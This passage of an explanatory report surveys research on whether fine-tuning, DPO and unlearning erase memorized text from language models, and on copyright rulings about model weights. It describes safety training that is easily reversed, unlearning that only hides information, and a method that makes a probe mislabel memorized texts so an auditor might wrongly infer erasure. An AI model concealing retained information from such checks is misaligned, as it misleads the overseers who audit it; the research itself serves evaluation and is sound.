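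The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations. They then looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier's, and found that many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Finally, they used DPO to train the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

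The toxic vectors had hardly changed. DPO had made tiny adjustments across many layers, which together shifted the activations away from the patterns that trigger the toxic neurons. To check this, the researchers made the trigger patterns of seven toxic neurons ten times as strong. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, as high as before DPO. The edit contained no insults, so the model must have kept its ability to produce them.

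Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, argue that this account is incomplete. They repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each original model, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their average activity after DPO. This produced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, while changing those neurons lowered it only to 0.488.

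The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons in these layers. About half pushed the model toward toxic language and half pushed it away, with a net reduction in toxicity. Yang and colleagues therefore dispute which neurons matter, but they too found that the vectors were nearly identical before and after DPO. Both groups suggest that the KL penalty keeps the changes small. Mukherjee and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because they counted how many weights changed, not how far each one moved.

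The toxicity experiments show that DPO can suppress a behaviour without erasing what produces it, but they can't show that a long memorised passage survives intact. An insult needs only a word or two, while reciting a page needs hundreds of correct choices in a row. A slight shift in the activations could leave a model able to swear but unable to recite the page without errors.

The output layer, which turns a model's final activations into a score for each token, provides similar evidence. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) compared this layer in the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the 30 strongest directions promoted the same groups of tokens in both versions. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, some groups changed substantially, but both versions contained groups of words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. This shows that fine-tuning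 can leave unwanted vocabulary in place, but it doesn't show that the models store texts containing those words.

### Facts that become easier to recall

Training with rewards can also help a model recall what pretraining stored. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), using facts that two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models had failed to give in three attempts.

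1. They searched large text collections to estimate how often each fact appeared in pretraining data.
2. They trained the models on facts that never appeared there, rewarding correct answers.
3. They tested the models on different facts that appeared often. These involved other kinds of relation, so a model trained on birthplaces, for example, would not face more birthplaces in the test.

Recall of the test facts rose from zero to 10.1% in the 8-billion-weight model and to 7.05% in the 30-billion-weight one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training facts raised recall to less than 1% in both. Since the training data didn't contain the test facts, the models had probably learned them in pretraining.

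Most of the gain came from repeatedly training the model on its own new attempts. Recall reached only 2.4% when the researchers collected the 8B model's correct answers once and trained on them, but 9.62% when they collected new ones throughout training, even without penalising wrong answers.

Some of the improvement might come from how the researchers chose the test facts, because a model that fails three times may succeed on the fourth attempt by luck. The low score after supervised fine-tuning suggests this effect is small. The experiment also started from instruction-tuned models, so it can't show whether earlier fine-tuning made these facts hard to recall or whether they were always hard to recall.

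Prompts alone can have a similar effect. On questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 23.7 percentage points below DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason. When the prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy of codes before answering, the gap fell to 7.5 points. The prompt didn't change the weights, so DeepSeek-V3 must already have held much of the missing information. But a model can't reconstruct the exact wording of a page from related knowledge, as it can with a fact.

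### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a general explanation for why fine-tuning is easy to undo. They argue, using the link between prediction and compression, that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to move them back toward what they learned in pretraining.

Suppose a model compresses a huge pretraining dataset D₁ and a much smaller alignment dataset D₂. Someone then adds a very small third dataset, D₃. As D₃ grows, the model gets worse at compressing the other two. The theorem compares how fast this happens:

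rate of loss on D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of loss on D₁.

If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, performance on the alignment data gets worse roughly 10,000 times as fast as performance on the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

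The result depends on a greatly simplified picture of a language model. Ji and colleagues represent each text as a string of zeros and ones, and each dataset as a tree whose branches are the possible continuations. They assume that the model captures the tree perfectly down to some depth and nothing below it. They also assume that the datasets don't overlap and that the frequencies of their texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. They name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

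A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes the model compresses all three datasets together, as if the alignment data were shuffled into the pretraining corpus. In practice, models are trained on the datasets in sequence, and later data can affect the weights far more than its size would suggest. Because the theorem doesn't account for the order of training, it can't by itself predict what a later round will undo.

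In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were large, such as 0.159 compared with 0.202, while the smallest was 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. But the two directions trained on different answers, and the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

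In the other set, they trained models on up to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first training scored better before the second round but got worse faster during it, and the decline then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This fits elasticity, but the second round taught the opposite behaviour, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model returned to its pretrained state. Training on neutral data and measuring the distance from the base model would be a better test.

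None of this measures whether a model can reproduce text verbatim. The experiments use training loss, sentiment and safety scores, and the theorem concerns average compression over a whole dataset, which a single book barely affects. The simplified model also leaves out everything below a certain depth of the tree, where the later words of a long passage would be.

Elasticity suggests that recitation should return after almost any further training. The recovery experiments support this only in part, because training GPT-4o on Murakami's novels brought back long passages but training it on invented stories did not. Recovery clearly depends on the training text, which a general pull toward pretraining doesn't explain.

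### Is fine-tuning superficial?

Several other findings suggest that fine-tuning changes little inside the model. Yang and colleagues describe earlier research in which aligned models differed from base models mainly in the first few tokens of their answers, and removing a carefully chosen 3% of the weights undid safety training. If the first result also holds for recitation, an aligned model might avoid starting a passage but still predict the rest well.

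In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues instead that fine-tuning, unlike a product's filters, writes new habits, including habits of avoidance, into the same weights that hold knowledge and skills. Lin says people are wrong to picture it as a removable safety filter around a neutral core. Because the weights are shared, fine-tuning may damage abilities that nobody meant to change, and Lin recommends testing for such losses.

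Lin's argument is conceptual, but there is evidence for it. Supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all of the weights, and DPO's effect on toxic language involves neurons throughout the model. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which models became worse at recalling facts after fine-tuning, a loss known as the "alignment tax". Their own results suggest that some of these facts, though not necessarily all, are still in the model but harder to reach. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars, supervised fine-tuning first suppressed a rule and, if it went on long enough, erased it.

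Fine-tuning can change the weights that hold a text without destroying the text, as the recovery of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from the aligned Llama 3.1 70B showed. The effect on that book was shallow, though it couldn't have been switched off like a filter. Fine-tuning may have damaged other texts more, especially those the base model could barely recite.

### What fine-tuning itself stores

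Fine-tuning also stores text in the weights. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's message in its chat format and let it generate text. These markers had appeared only in the model's fine-tuning data, so they worked as a cue for that data. The chat format can therefore make fine-tuning text easier to extract, even though it makes pretraining text harder to extract.

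The researchers compared the outputs with the model's 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples. Hardly any matched closely character by character. They then used a second model to score similarity of meaning and found, by their estimate, at least ten times as many matches. In one case, OLMo reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked answer almost exactly but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. That output scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity of meaning but only 0.699 for similarity of characters.

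A high score for similarity in meaning is weaker evidence of memorization than a long verbatim match. Many arithmetic exercises resemble one another, so a model could closely match a training example without having stored it. A negative control would show how often this happens. Whether or not the model had memorized the extracted material, training a base model on it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

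Models can also store details that they never had to produce in training. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital records. The patients' names appeared in the records but not in the plans. The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus its first letter, and counted how many names it completed correctly.

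| Model | Correct names, base | Correct names, fine-tuned | Different names, base | Different names, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 91 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 47 | 12 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | 57 | 22 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 | 41 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 70 | 44 | 36 |

The records are private, so the base models' scores mostly show how many names a model can guess. After fine-tuning, the smaller models scored higher than their base versions, while the two largest models in the table scored lower. Llama 3.2 1B gave the same number of different names as before, but gave them more often. Fine-tuning also made names in the records more probable on average in the 1B model, though part of that increase could come from learning where names appear in such documents.

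Szep and colleagues then applied DPO, with a masked version of each text as the better answer and the original as the worse one. The model leaked fewer names, and DPO did especially well compared with most other methods when they sampled 32 outputs per prompt. As with pretraining text, this could mean that DPO either erased the names or suppressed them.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own output, so it can store its own mistakes. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that this happens.

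Storing new text doesn't necessarily erase the old. Barmina and colleagues compared three stages of DFM Decoder's extra pretraining, mostly on Danish text. Recitation of the Danish data rose at each stage, while recitation of the older English data showed no consistent trend. This was ordinary next-token training, so the result doesn't show what preference training would do.

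## What does remove stored text from a model?

The surest way to keep a text out of a model's weights is never to train on it. Most of the many methods for removing a text afterwards only make it harder to retrieve, and brief further training often brings it back. Two methods from 2026 resist such retraining much better, but their developers tested them on short facts and on behaviours such as flattery, not on long passages.

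### What a test of removal must show

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. They take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If θ is the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure and Y the answer, then U has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

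where I is mutual information. If the organization had begun in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from the randomness of training.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers look for signs that the information is still there. A convincing case for removal needs all of the following:

- The model fails to recall the text under many kinds of prompt. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which supposedly unlearned information came back when someone rephrased a question or translated it.
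- It still fails after further training on related material that doesn't contain the text.
- Its internal activations show no more trace of the text than those of a model that never trained on it.

Each test needs a comparison model that was never trained on the removed data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn some of their training pictures, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. They then trained the classifiers further, using only pictures the classifiers were supposed to remember, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%, so the first classifiers must have retained information about them.

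A score below chance can also be a sign that information remains in a model after unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a test of whether a language model's intermediate layers favor a right answer over a random wrong one. Without any information about the answer, they should favor the right one half the time. After a common kind of unlearning, some layers favored it only about a fifth of the time. To score that consistently below chance, the model must still contain information that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

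### Keeping text out during pretraining

Developers can delete repeated text before training starts. In 2022, Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about a tenth as often. The same year, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Deduplication takes little compute and doesn't seem to harm the model. But it misses near-duplicates, and it made no clear difference when Nasr and colleagues compared two Pythia models.

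Another method, the goldfish loss, leaves some tokens, such as one in four, out of the training loss (Hans et al., 2024, *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*). The model still reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The method uses the preceding words to choose which tokens to skip, so it skips the same ones in every exact copy of a passage. Otherwise, the model could learn them from another copy. Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss.

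A model trained with the goldfish loss may still store much of the text. In a 50-token passage, the loss would skip about 12 tokens. If the model predicts each skipped token at 2.5 bits and has memorized the rest perfectly, the passage takes about 30 bits to encode, and the model recites it about once in a billion attempts. An unseen passage would take 125 bits at the same 2.5 bits per token. The goldfish loss therefore prevents exact recitation much better than it prevents storage. The model also learns from fewer tokens, so it may need more training to reach the same quality.

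Filtering removes unwanted documents before a model trains on them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and filtering caused no apparent loss of other abilities. The models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

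That experiment concerned knowledge, which a model can infer from other documents more easily than it can infer exact wording. Filtering should therefore work even better against recitation, provided the filter catches every copy and long quotation. This is difficult, as Phi 4's recitation of widely copied quotations showed. Filtering also can't help a model that has already trained on the text, unless the developer repeats pretraining.

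### Where memorized passages sit in the network

Removing a passage from a trained model would be easier if the passage had its own place in the weights. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for such a place in GPT-Neo 125M, using 442 passages that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens. They calculated each weight's gradient, which measures how much a small change to that weight would affect the model's predictions of the passage.

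Memorization was spread across many layers, with relatively large gradients in the lower ones. One attention head near the bottom of the network stood out. It focused on rare, distinctive words in the prompt, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe". Such words can strongly affect recitation. In one case, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the correct continuation from 50 tokens to five.

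The researchers then trained the model to stop reciting, but adjusted only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This worked better than adjusting all the weights and did less damage to the model's other continuations. Adjusting a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work.

This suggests that a passage might depend on a small set of weights, but Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that much of the text remained after attempts to remove it. They applied this method and two others to GPT-Neo 125M, then tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt, moving its start or end or replacing a word with a similar one. After sparse fine-tuning or gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the passage badly, the model still produced the full 50 tokens for 22% of the passages when given the original prompts, and for 56% when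 given the altered ones. The third method, switching off selected neurons, held up better but often made the model repeat itself. Changing a few weights can evidently stop some prompts from producing a passage while others still produce it.

Huang and colleagues' other experiments help explain why. They continued training two copies of a small Pythia model on almost the same data, but included some new passages for only one copy. The copy trained without those passages could still predict about a quarter of the tokens that the other had memorized. The researchers then copied activations from the model trained on the passages into the other model as it processed the opening of a passage. Replacing the activations at one point in the network could make that model produce the next token or two of the passage, but almost never the next four.

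When a transplant produced the right token, the second copy could often do part of the computation with its own weights, which had never trained on the passage. So the model seems to combine scattered information about the passage with its general ability to write English. This makes it hard to remove a passage cleanly, because damaging the general ability makes the model worse at everything, while leaving it intact may let the model rebuild the passage from what remains. The detailed experiments used models of 160 million weights or fewer, so larger models may be organised differently.

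### Training a model to forget

Ordinary training on other text can slowly wear away what a model has memorized, as Comma's further pretraining on mostly Danish text suggests. Deliberate unlearning is faster, and usually starts with a forget set of unwanted text and a retain set of text the model should still handle well.

The most direct method, gradient difference, minimises

−L_forget + α × L_retain,

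where each L is the model's loss on one of the sets. It makes predictions worse on the forget set, and α controls how strongly it protects the retain set. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's activations toward a random direction when it reads the unwanted text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is an adaptation of DPO that treats the unwanted text as the worse answer and has no better answer to compare it with.

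Unlearning and safety fine-tuning can therefore use nearly the same mathematics, but they have different aims. If a chatbot declines to recite a novel, safety fine-tuning has worked, even if the novel is still in the weights. The developer may want some texts to stay in the weights, such as public-domain poems that the chatbot can quote on request. Unlearning is supposed to produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the text, under any prompt and after any further training.

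In practice, dedicated unlearning often achieves little more than safety fine-tuning does. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) write in *RepSelect* that RLHF and DPO suppress unwanted outputs well enough but are easy to reverse, and that most dedicated unlearning methods are also easy to reverse.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger devised a test that can reveal hidden facts without teaching them again:

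1. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and made the model unlearn all of them.
2. They retrained the model on four fifths of the facts, as multiple-choice questions.
3. They tested it on the remaining fifth.

If unlearning had only trained the model not to answer, the retraining should restore its answers on all the facts, including the last fifth. The model should do no better than guess on that fifth if unlearning had removed the facts.

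The researchers tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, retraining recovered many of the years the model had been trained to forget.

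The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge the retraining recovered, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 64% on questions with four choices, 88% of that is about 56%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model has recovered 31 of the 39 points that depended on knowledge. That is about 80%, which is still far from removal.

Facts the researchers had taught the model themselves were easier to remove. They fine-tuned it on random birthdays for invented people, then made it unlearn the birthdays. With two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so these methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that experiments on newly inserted facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is for pretraining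 data.

Low accuracy after retraining doesn't prove removal either. If each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, retraining a model on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case. They taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them and keep others available. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining raised it to 83%. Retraining can therefore uncover some selective hiding, though perhaps not every kind.

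### What later methods have achieved

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, 2026) and Sondej and colleagues explain in similar ways why unlearning is so easy to undo. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For text about viruses, the directions with the most variation reflect common words and broad topics, such as outbreaks, while those with less variation reflect details, such as a particular viral strain. Ordinary unlearning mainly disturbs the high-variation directions. This harms the model's general abilities, and retraining on related text quickly reverses the disturbance.

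For a simplified, linear model, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of a change that retraining reverses in direction k:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ_k² × T).

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining has reversed 95% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the highest-variance directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training mostly changes the lower-variance ones.

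They ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. They got their best results by combining their method with *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which filters the strong directions out of each weight update. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing gives about 25%.

| Facts | Original model | RMU, after retraining | Combined method, before retraining | Combined method, after retraining |
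|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The combined method also only slightly lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge, from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%, compared with 45.5% to 56.8% for RMU. The method is a large improvement on those of 2024, and its result for the biology facts is close to guessing. But Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether special prompts or rounding the weights would bring the facts back.

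Sondej and colleagues' method, RepSelect, also weakens the strong directions in each update. They tested it on three models and five datasets, covering facts and unwanted behaviours. After retraining, the drop in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five common methods. RepSelect also resisted prompting. When the prompt included five examples from the same subject, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on hazardous biology was 0.1% with RepSelect and 51.7% without unlearning.

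An unlearning method can greatly outperform others and still remove little of what a model stores. After retraining, RepSelect lowered the probability of answers that encouraged animal abuse by about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this makes a 50-token answer about 1,000 times less probable. That is a difference of about 10 bits. The same change would raise the code length of a memorized passage from 0.7 bits to about 11 bits, far below the 125 bits for an unseen passage. The model would rarely recite the passage, but nearly all of it would still be stored.

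### Cutting memorized text out of the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorized text in bulk, without first specifying each passage. They split some of the weight matrices in OLMo 2 7B into components and estimated each component's curvature (how sharply the loss would rise if that component changed), averaged over about 20 million tokens of text.

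A component that helps with many texts has noticeable average curvature. One that helps the model recite a single passage may matter greatly for that passage and hardly at all for other texts, so its average curvature is low. The researchers deleted the low-curvature components from three of the model's layers.

Deleting low-curvature components cut exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% on training passages that the model had recited almost perfectly, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on a separate set of memorized historical quotations. An earlier method, which learns what to delete from examples of memorized text, cut recitation to 6.0% on the training passages but only to 60.0% on the quotations. Deleting low-curvature components therefore also works on passages that nobody has listed, but it is less suited to removing one book and keeping everything else.

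The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, a cost of about 0.26 bits per token. It also affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

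In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reasoned correctly to the last step, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The model also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives dropped by 78%, while its accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. This fits Feldman's argument that a learner has to memorize rare cases to get them right. A method that removes memorization in general will therefore remove some of that useful knowledge.

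A drop in recitation also does not show whether retraining would bring the passages back. Deleting a component destroys any information stored only there, but other layers may hold enough information for the model to reconstruct part of a passage.

### Looking for an internal trace

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for signs of memorization in a model's activations. They paired memorized texts, such as the MIT software licence, with paraphrases in a similar style that the model couldn't recite. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations to tell the two kinds of text apart. They then tested it on a pair it hadn't seen, so it couldn't succeed just by recognizing one particular text.

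The probe might still succeed because the originals and the paraphrases differ in style, so Rupa and Andy also measured how well a probe could separate two sets of paraphrases that the model hadn't memorized. They subtracted this from the main result. In Pythia 70M, the probe's remaining advantage averaged 32 percentage points.

An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, showed an advantage of 19 points. It can't have memorized anything, so well over half of the average effect may not come from memorization. The last layer provides better evidence, with an advantage of 24 points in the trained model and slightly below zero in the untrained one.

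Rupa and Andy then applied four published unlearning methods to Pythia 70M. The probe's accuracy in the last layer stayed at 92.9% for three of them and fell to 85.7% for RMU. The small number of texts weakens this evidence. Even with randomly shuffled labels, the best score across five layers reached 92.9% about one time in twenty. In a much smaller model trained on invented secrets, an edit to the weights cut the probability of reciting them from 97.8% to less than 0.01%, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 100%.

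Their own method trains the model so that memorized and other texts look alike in the direction the probe reads. A new probe on the last layer then mislabelled every held-out text. Reversing its answers gives 100% accuracy, so the score of 0% is not proof of erasure, though an auditor might take it as such. As in *Erase or Hide?*, a result far below chance means that the information is still there.

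The probe detects that the model processes memorized texts differently, but it doesn't recover their wording. A model could conceivably still process a text differently after losing most of its words. A remaining difference is therefore a reason to doubt a claim of removal, but it doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct the text.

Even training a model to imitate one that never memorized the text may leave a trace of it. Rupa and Andy trained a model that had memorized the secrets to copy the outputs of one that hadn't. The trained model stopped reproducing the secrets, but the probe still scored 92.2% on it, compared with at most 66.1% on the model it copied.

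*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) avoids this problem by training a new network, with random initial weights, to imitate an unlearned model. The new network's weights have never held the unwanted text, so it can learn only what the unlearned model's outputs reveal. Sondej and colleagues consider this effective but say it takes nearly as much compute as pretraining. With a similar amount of compute, a developer who still has the training data could delete the text and retrain the model.

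## Is a model that can recite a work a copy of it?

A model that can recite a whole novel from its opening words contains the novel much as a compressed file would. The law is less settled on whether such a model is a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. A week earlier, the English High Court had ruled that an image model was not a copy of the photographs used to train it. The two courts considered very different evidence. No U.S. court had decided the question when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026.

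### What developers and scholars say

In 2023, OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office that its models don't store copies of the information they learn from, and Google made a similar statement. That December, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Its complaint showed GPT-4 continuing an article about the city's taxi industry for hundreds of words with only scattered changes, such as "yellow cabs" for "signature yellow cabs". OpenAI called such prompting misuse and suggested that the newspaper had told the model to regurgitate or had picked its examples from many attempts. On this view, any copying starts with the user's prompt, and the model is a neutral tool.

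Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that memorization happens during training, before any user writes a prompt. They also reject the comparison with a video recorder, which copies any programme equally well, because a model is much better at producing some texts than others. They conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it under copyright law. They don't say that such a copy is illegal or take a position on how courts should decide the lawsuits.

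The developers' statement is true of most of the training data, but GPT-4o's long recitations of *Coraline* show that it is not true of every work.

Lemley and Cooper agree that the weights encode memorized works, but they find the U.S. statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful in deciding whether a model is a copy. They think courts applying current law will most likely adopt a functional test, under which a model counts as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley discloses having represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss.

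### Does it matter that nobody can read the weights?

In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a perforated piano roll was not a copy of the music, because people couldn't read it the way they could read a score. Congress rejected that approach in the Copyright Act of 1976, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method and from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. A compressed file on a disk fits this definition even though its bytes look like noise. So the fact that people can't read a model's weights is a poor reason to say that the weights can't contain a copy.

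A better objection is that a compressed file needs only a standard program to open it, whereas a model also needs the right prompt. A few words were enough for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but other books came out of Llama only in pieces, each prompted with the words before it. Someone without the book couldn't supply those words, so the model is a poor substitute for buying it. This affects how much the author is harmed, but not whether the text is in the weights.

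### A text that appears only some of the time

Courts applying copyright law have not had to decide whether something that might or might not output a work is a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper treat this as the main legal difficulty, because most language model products choose tokens at random.

But the random choice doesn't change the weights. A music player that picked at random from seven stored songs would still contain all seven, so a moderate probability of reciting a text is no reason to deny that the text is stored.

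If a model has only a tiny probability of producing a passage, some of the information needed to reproduce it has to come from outside the weights. There is no mathematical threshold at which a partly stored passage becomes a copy, so the threshold would have to be a legal decision. One possible threshold is that the passage is "straightforward to extract", but this leaves open whether a passage that takes a thousand attempts to extract qualifies.

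The table applies two possible tests to results from earlier experiments. The first is whether someone could reconstruct a substantial part of the work by any means, which is how Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorization. The second is the one Lemley and Cooper expect courts to use.

| Work and model | Evidence | Reconstruction by any means | Straightforward extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B | Nearly the whole book from a few words | Copy | Copy |
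| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | At most 11 consecutive words before further training, 394 after | Copy of large parts | Probably not a copy |
| *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B | 68.5% memorized, but only 12.3% expected after 100,000 attempts per passage | Arguably a copy of large parts | At most a copy of small parts |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% coverage, no more than stock phrases would explain | Not a copy | Not a copy |

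The tests give the same result in extreme cases but different results for works that are stored in the weights and that ordinary users can't extract. Safety fine-tuning matters most for these works.

### When a model has learned not to recite

Filters don't change a model's weights, and long passages can remain in the weights after safety fine-tuning. A refusal to recite a work therefore doesn't show whether the weights contain it.

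If the test is how easily a work can be extracted, a model that refuses to recite the work might not count as a copy. Chen and colleagues' model, for example, recited some memorized web passages when a system message permitted copying and almost none when the message forbade it. Strangely, the same weights might then count as a copy with one message and not with the other. The result could also depend on who has the weights. OpenAI controls how people use GPT-4o, but anyone who downloads Llama can remove its chat format or train it further.

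Still, a good argument for considering access is that copyright protects authors' markets, and a text that no reader can obtain doesn't compete with the book. But a court can consider this after accepting that a copy exists. Google's complete book scans are copies, for example, but a U.S. appeals court held in 2015 that making them was fair use, partly because the public sees only snippets.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup assumed, without deciding, that the trained models retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books, and still held that training on the books was fair use. The plaintiffs had not alleged that any infringing output reached users. Treating whether a model contains a copy as a separate question from whether the copying is lawful seems better than making the existence of a copy depend on whether a chatbot will recite the text. But this approach relies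 on fair use, a flexible defence that German law doesn't have.

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns and store no specific texts.

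The Munich Regional Court rejected that defence on 11 November 2025. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court found two separate acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in the output shown to the user. According to the law firm CMS, the main step in the court's reasoning was that it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, because the model could still reproduce them in recognisable form.

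The court also looked at how the model produced the lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage on token probabilities, which were "often close to 100%" for the memorized content. Researchers use this kind of peaked distribution as evidence of storage.

OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. The court accepted that the exception could cover copies made while assembling the training data, but did not extend it to memorization, because the lyrics that remained in the finished model served no further analysis. The same training run may therefore be lawful except for the songs the model memorizes, and nobody knows in advance which songs those will be.

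GEMA won an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, but lost its claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the injunction also forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. If the lyrics are in the weights, an output filter alone wouldn't be enough to comply, and OpenAI might have to remove the lyrics from the model or move the model out of Germany.

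### Photographs in London

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025).

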